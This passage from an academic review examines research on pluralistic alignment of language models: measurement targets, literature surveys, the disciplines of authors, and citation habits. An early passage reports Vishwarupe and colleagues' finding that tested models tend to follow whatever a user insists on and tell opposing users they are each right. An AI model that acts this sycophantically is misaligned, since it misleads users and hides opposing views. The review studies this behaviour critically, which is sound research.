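The best reply from the technical side is that measuring anything requires simplifying it. Sorensen and colleagues could show that alignment training moved models away from people's survey answers only because they had reduced pluralism to a distance between two distributions. Critics of this work also simplify when they make their own proposals. Kasirzadeh proposes value cards, and the NeurIPS abstract that shares her title promises metrics for the depth and breadth of pluralism.

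Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, make a similar concession about the roadmap's three targets: "They measure what they measure." All three give computer science at Oxford as their first affiliation, and two also list the university's Institute for Ethics in AI, of which Tasioulas was the first director. They object that a model can meet such a target while agreeing with everyone. If 60 users support a policy, 40 oppose it and the model tells each of them that they are right, its answers match the population exactly, but no user sees an opposing view.

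Vishwarupe and colleagues draw on Berlin, Bernard Williams and Rawls for the idea that disagreement should stay visible, and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. From these they derive a score for whether a model changes its position because of a reason or because the user insists. They ran 198 tests on one model and 100 on another, and found that both tended to follow the user and scored low on revising for good reasons. The score passes the use test because it could not be defined without the ideas about disagreement and reasons. It is also a simplification, which they acknowledge by asking whose idea of a "principled" change it reflects.

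Smart and colleagues read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The need to measure can explain the first figure and perhaps the second, but it doesn't excuse everything philosophers object to, because researchers who measure preferences can still state in a sentence what preferences leave out. Smart and colleagues chose the papers by starting from four well-known works on training models, so their figures describe alignment research in general, not pluralistic alignment specifically.

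Smart and colleagues' review also shows how much can be lost by scoring papers on questions with fixed answers. Their annotators agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper treated value as one thing or several. The review puts overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 figures it lists average 70%.

In 2020, Gabriel raised a harder problem for the technical reply. He pointed out that reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism, because both aim to maximise a total. Rights are more difficult to express as a reward, because they forbid certain acts however large the benefit. A developer who turns moral values into a score might therefore leave out what matters most to someone who believes in rights, though a utilitarian would lose little.

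## What reviews of the literature show about fields and venues

Philosophers have written few enough papers on pluralistic alignment to read one at a time, but the technical literature is now so large that reviewers read it in bulk. In October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani completed a survey of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects, which can be used to study where those works appeared and who wrote them. Two other reviews from 2026, one of pluralistic alignment and one of alignment research in general, help to check the findings.

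### Where the 70 works appeared

Wu and Bodhwani list 84 references and treat 14 as supporting literature. From the other 70, they choose 29 for a matrix that sorts works by the roadmap's three targets and by three kinds of reference group: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. They include a work only if it pursues one of the targets and specifies the people whose answers define success.

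| Venue | All 70 works | The 29 in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Language-processing conferences | 26 (37%) | 14 (48%) |
| Machine learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR) | 10 (14%) | 3 (10%) |
| AAAI, a general AI conference | 4 (6%) | 1 (3%) |
| Meetings on AI ethics or fairness | 2 (3%) | 0 |
| Workshops | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |
| Preprint only | 22 (31%) | 8 (28%) |
| Journals | 0 | 0 |

The roadmap and the first dedicated workshop appeared at machine learning conferences, but language processing venues now publish more of this work than venues in any other field. None of the 70 works appeared in a journal, and only one of the 14 supporting works did, a 2022 article about disagreement among annotators in a language processing journal.

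The literature is also very young. Three of the works date from 2023, eight from 2024, 22 from 2025 and 37 from 2026.

Wu and Bodhwani label three of the 70 works as position or conceptual papers, and none of the three is among the 29 in the matrix. One of the three is the 2024 roadmap, the source of the matrix's three targets. They code it as naming no reference group, although its experiment compared models with people's answers to opinion surveys. Another coder might have included it, but Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge that only one person coded the works, so nobody can measure how often a second coder would have disagreed.

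### Who wrote them

Wu and Bodhwani don't record authors' affiliations. The counts in earlier sections cover the printed affiliations in six of the 70 works: the 2024 roadmap, *Value Kaleidoscope*, the two opinion datasets, the PRISM dataset, and Vishwarupe and colleagues' paper on models that agree with everyone. These six list 64 author names, with 30 in computing, two in other social science, one in philosophy and 31 whose field is unknown, mostly because only an employer is printed. Six prominent papers are a poor sample of the 70, and the field is unknown for nearly half of the names, so these counts can't give a reliable share for any field.

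A rougher count covers all 70 works, which list about 380 author names. It includes only people whose post or doctorate outside computing is well known, so it gives a minimum for each field.

| Field group, by post or training | Author names (of about 380) | Works with at least one (of 70) | 2024 workshop papers with at least one (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and political theory | at least 4 (1%) | at least 4 (6%) | at least 3 (7%) |
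| Empirical political science | at least 2 (0.5%) | at least 2 (3%) | at least 1 (2%) |
| Other social and behavioural science | at least 8 (2%) | at least 6 (9%) | at least 5 (11%) |

The shares are close to those from the 2024 workshop, although the papers were chosen differently. Workshop authors decided for themselves that their work belonged, while two reviewers at Amazon searched for the papers counted here. Both counts probably miss doctoral students and less well-known researchers from outside computing.

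The four philosophers are John Tasioulas on *Value Kaleidoscope*, Amanda Askell on GlobalOpinionQA, Iason Gabriel on *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh on *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research*. Each was the only philosopher on a team of 6 to 18 people. Two of Kasirzadeh's five co-authors on the 2026 paper, Jillian Fisher and Mitchell Gordon, had also worked on the 2024 roadmap, which had no philosophers among its authors.

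The political scientists are Georgina Evans, who also worked on *Value Profiles*, and Karen Long Jusko, who worked on Community Alignment, a large preference dataset. Psychologists are more common. Kurt Gray and Danica Dillion, for example, helped build a test of language models from the World Values Survey.

Only one of the 70 works has a single author, the computer scientist Rachel Freedman. Philosophers usually write alone, so either they don't write this literature or the search missed their work.

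### What the search could find

Wu and Bodhwani looked for papers by keyword, by the names of known methods and benchmarks, and by following citations backwards and forwards from papers already found. Their keywords paired terms for language models with phrases such as "pluralistic alignment", "heterogeneous preferences" and "survey response distributions". They checked the records in archives that computer scientists use, including the ACL Anthology for language processing, OpenReview for machine learning, and arXiv. In August 2026 they ran extra searches, some restricted to computing venues and the publication pages of research laboratories. They name no index of philosophy or political science journals, such as PhilPapers.

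Gabriel's 2020 article, which isn't among the 84 references, shows how a review can miss a philosopher's work. The article discusses "pluralistic value alignment", so a search for the exact phrase "pluralistic alignment" would not find it. Requiring a term for language models could also exclude it, because it predates ChatGPT, and a search restricted to computing venues would not cover *Minds and Machines*, which published it. Citation tracing should have led to it, because the roadmap's first sentence cites it, but it would still have had to pass a screen for records explicitly about differing human preferences, pluralistic behaviour or data on disagreement.

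Shetty, Naseem and colleagues posted a second survey, *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (2026), in March on Preprints.org, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed. All six list only their universities, but they work in language processing. They don't explain how they searched for papers. About 30 of Wu and Bodhwani's 70 works also appear in their survey, and many of the rest came out after March.

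Seven works from earlier sections have at least one author with a post or doctorate in philosophy or political theory. The two surveys treat them differently.

| Work | Among Wu and Bodhwani's 70 | In Shetty and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|
| *Value Kaleidoscope* | Yes | Yes |
| Durmus and colleagues on global opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Gabriel on values and alignment | No | Yes |
| Conitzer and colleagues on social choice | No | Yes |
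| Kasirzadeh's workshop paper | No | No |
| Ovadya and colleagues on democratic AI | No | No |
| LaCroix on relative principals | No | No |

Wu and Bodhwani include two of the seven works. Shetty and colleagues include four, or four of six excluding LaCroix's, which he presented later in the year. The two works in both surveys are datasets, each by a large team with one philosopher. Works that philosophers wrote alone appear least often, with only Gabriel's in either survey.

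These gaps suggest how far off the 6% could be. Adding the five missing works to Wu and Bodhwani's list would give philosophy nine works of 75, or 12%, and about 3% of the author names. This correction favors philosophy, because it adds only works with philosophers among their authors, and the search must have missed computing papers too. Philosophy's share of papers would reach a fifth only if the search had missed 13 solo articles by philosophers and nothing else. That isn't impossible, since journals publish a good deal about AI and values that never mentions language models. But those 13 articles would raise philosophy's share of the names only to about 4%. So a better search could change the paper share considerably, but the author share would stay small under almost any correction.

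### Theory in the March survey

Shetty and colleagues cite more of the theory, but they give it a minor place. They cite Gabriel in the introduction and in the review of earlier surveys, and Conitzer and colleagues in the introduction. They mention Caputo's work on legal theory and Fisher and colleagues' paper on political neutrality in a single sentence near the end, under "Other Framework Extensions". Their main diagram, which sorts more than 60 methods by target, includes none of these four works. It has 32 entries for steerable pluralism, 18 for distributional pluralism and nine for Overton pluralism, with five more covering all three. Overton pluralism is also the rarest target in Wu and Bodhwani's matrix, with four of 38 entries. It is the target that most needs someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and political theorists have written a great deal about that question.

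Shetty and colleagues open their definitions with a quotation from Rawls, who says that a modern democratic society contains many "incompatible yet reasonable comprehensive doctrines". They date it to 1971, the year of *A Theory of Justice*, but it comes from *Political Liberalism* (1993), in which Rawls revised the earlier book partly because he thought it had underestimated this kind of disagreement.

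The definition that follows doesn't fit the quotation. Shetty and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it reflects an interpretation or solution "that the majority of the population would agree upon", but Rawls's point was that people can be reasonable and still disagree with the majority. In the paper's own example, 80% of a population opposes a cut in immigration and 20% supports it. Read literally, the definition puts only opposition to the cut in the Overton window, so a model could satisfy Overton pluralism by giving one side. Shetty and colleagues may have meant that most people would accept the answer as reasonable, whether or not they share it, which would be closer to the roadmap. Either way, the reference to Rawls fails the use test, because the definition would be the same, and a little less puzzling, without it.

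Social science is far more visible in the data. Shetty and colleagues list 39 datasets suitable for testing pluralism. Ten draw on surveys, opinion polls or psychological inventories. Another uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and another uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. None comes from a philosophical text or a theory of democracy.

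### What alignment papers mean by values

Smart and colleagues studied what researchers mean by "values" in alignment research in general, which neither survey covers. They started from four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback, written mainly by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They collected 576 papers citing those four, ranked them by citations, and kept 94 that treated values as a central subject. Two annotators from the team read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, usually by choosing between two opposed answers or "not applicable".

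| Finding | Share of the 94 papers | Annotators agreed on | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Names no group whose values count | 91% | 80–87% | 0.30 |

The last row has a range because the review reports agreement on two nearly identical questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters when nearly every paper gets the same answer. Two annotators who each said "no" to a random 90% of papers would agree on 82% of all papers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement of 80% or more on whether a paper names a group is less impressive than it sounds. Of the four findings, the one about preferences has the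 most reliable coding.

The annotators often disagreed about whether a paper was monist (one basic value) or pluralist (several), a question central to pluralistic alignment. They agreed 54% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of only 0.22. The definition of pluralism may be part of the problem. Smart and colleagues define it as the view that several things are good in themselves, then add that it recognises values as relative to cultures. These are separate claims, as the *Value Kaleidoscope* team had pointed out. Someone could think that honesty and kindness matter in every culture, which is pluralism without relativism, or that one culture cares only about honour and another only about happiness, which is relativism without pluralism. It isn't clear how an annotator should code either view.

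Experts also disagree about individual theories. Smart and colleagues classify Schwartz's theory as ultimately monist, because it says people resolve conflicts between values by ranking them. Kasirzadeh, however, recommends the same theory to developers who want to take value pluralism seriously. She seems to have the better case, since ranking honesty above kindness doesn't turn them into amounts of a single thing. Since specialists disagree about a well-known theory, it's not surprising that two annotators disagreed about technical papers that never define values.

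Another result appears to contain an error. Smart and colleagues report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated answers, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If the 29 were the other 23%, about 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the whole sample, so one of the figures must mean something else. It is probably still true that researchers often don't say how many people supplied the "human" preferences.

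The choice of papers also limits what the percentages show. The sample includes only papers that cite at least one of four works on training models, so the review was bound to find many papers that train models by maximising a score. It leaves out philosophical criticism of alignment that doesn't cite those works. The sample also ends in 2024, and only 11 of Wu and Bodhwani's 70 works date from then or earlier. At least two of those 11 are among the 94, including the GlobalOpinionQA paper. The review therefore mainly covers the kind of research that pluralistic alignment reacted against, along with a few early pluralistic papers.

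### Whether pluralistic work still rests on economics

Smart and colleagues nevertheless argue that even recent work on pluralistic alignment is "fundamentally rooted in the orthodox economic framework", by which they mean that a person's choices reveal their preferences and that a rational agent maximises the satisfaction of preferences. They give no separate figures for pluralistic papers, but Wu and Bodhwani's coding allows a rough test of this claim.

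The claim is best supported for preferences. Nearly all the methods in the survey start from people's answers, ratings or choices, and few record the reasons for them. Wu and Bodhwani themselves warn that a model can match how often people give an answer without learning their reasons. Someone who thinks values consist partly of reasons would say this literature has inherited the habit that Smart and colleagues criticise.

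Of the 29 works in the matrix, 21 judge a model at least partly by whether it reproduces the spread of people's answers or covers the range of their views. Neither test rewards a model for satisfying as many preferences as possible. In the invented city, where opinion on car-free streets splits 50, 30 and 20 percent, a model that always recommended the most popular option would please the largest group every time. Wu and Bodhwani would measure its distance from the residents by adding up the gaps between its shares and theirs and halving the total, which gives (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5. A model that gave the three answers in the same proportions as the residents would get a better score of 0, although it would recommend the most popular option only half the time.

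Pluralistic papers are also more often specific about whom they are meant to serve. At least 23 of the 70 works (33%) compare models with a particular country, region or subgroup, whereas only 9% of the 94 alignment papers name any group. The two reviews used different coding rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect if pluralistic research had changed something.

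A defender of the claim could cite training methods, but Smart and colleagues concede that maximisation is built into reinforcement learning. Finding it in a paper is therefore better evidence of the training method than of a theory of value. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, trains a model by maximising a reward and so would presumably count among the 87%, but its reward measures how many perspectives an answer covers, which need not be what anyone prefers. One could also train a model to respect rights by maximising a reward, although, as Gabriel pointed out, rights are harder to express as a reward.

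Some pluralistic alignment research still uses ideas from economics. *Learning Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each person a separate utility function, whereas older methods fitted one to everybody. The roadmap's jury benchmark uses a welfare function from economics. Both approaches allow for people wanting different things, but still assume that a number can represent what each person wants.

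How much economics is left also depends on whether social choice theory counts as economics. Smart and colleagues classify it inconsistently. They report that 9% of papers base values on principles instead of preferences, and both of their examples draw on social choice theory. Later they group it with rational choice theory, as a description of "idealized fictional agents". If it counts as economics, a good part of pluralistic alignment rests on economics, including the proposals by Conitzer and colleagues, but much less does if it counts as a source of principles. The claim is therefore right about the material this research uses but too broad about its goals.

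### Citations to other fields

Researchers can use another field's ideas without working with its members, and citations help show when they do. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle et al., 2023) analysed about 77,000 language processing papers and scored how widely their citations spread over different fields. The score fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest on record. Fewer than 8% of the citations went to linguistics, the subject closest to language processing. These figures stop before pluralistic alignment research began, but they describe the citation habits of the field that now publishes most of it.

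The reference lists of the pluralistic papers give newer measurements on a much smaller scale. About a quarter of the 2024 roadmap's 135 references are to works outside computing. Among the first 50 works in Shetty and colleagues' alphabetical list, the share is 10%, or five works: Gabriel's article, Caputo's paper on legal theory, a review of opinion polling by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, a psychology article on values in Europe, and the *Oxford English Dictionary*. None of Wu and Bodhwani's 84 references are to works outside computing. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because a position paper has to argue for its aims while a survey mostly cites the works it reviews. But newcomers often learn a subject from surveys, and those who started with Wu and Bodhwani's October survey would find no philosophy or political science in its references.

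Much of Wu and Bodhwani's advice comes from survey statistics, although they cite no work on survey methods. They tell researchers to report who was sampled, to weight answers to match the population, and to use partial pooling, which steadies the estimate for a small group by drawing on data from larger ones. Without these ideas they would have no standard for judging whether a model represents a subgroup, so survey research passes the use test.

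Wu and Bodhwani also raise questions that political theorists have long argued about. They distinguish finding out what people think from choosing what an AI system should do about it. They write that weighting views by population, giving each view equal weight and seeking consensus "encode different normative priorities", and that when the stakes are high the choice may need public participation or an institution to justify it. Gabriel made similar points in 2020. A reference list can't show whether Wu and Bodhwani worked these points out for themselves or absorbed them from papers whose authors had read the theorists.
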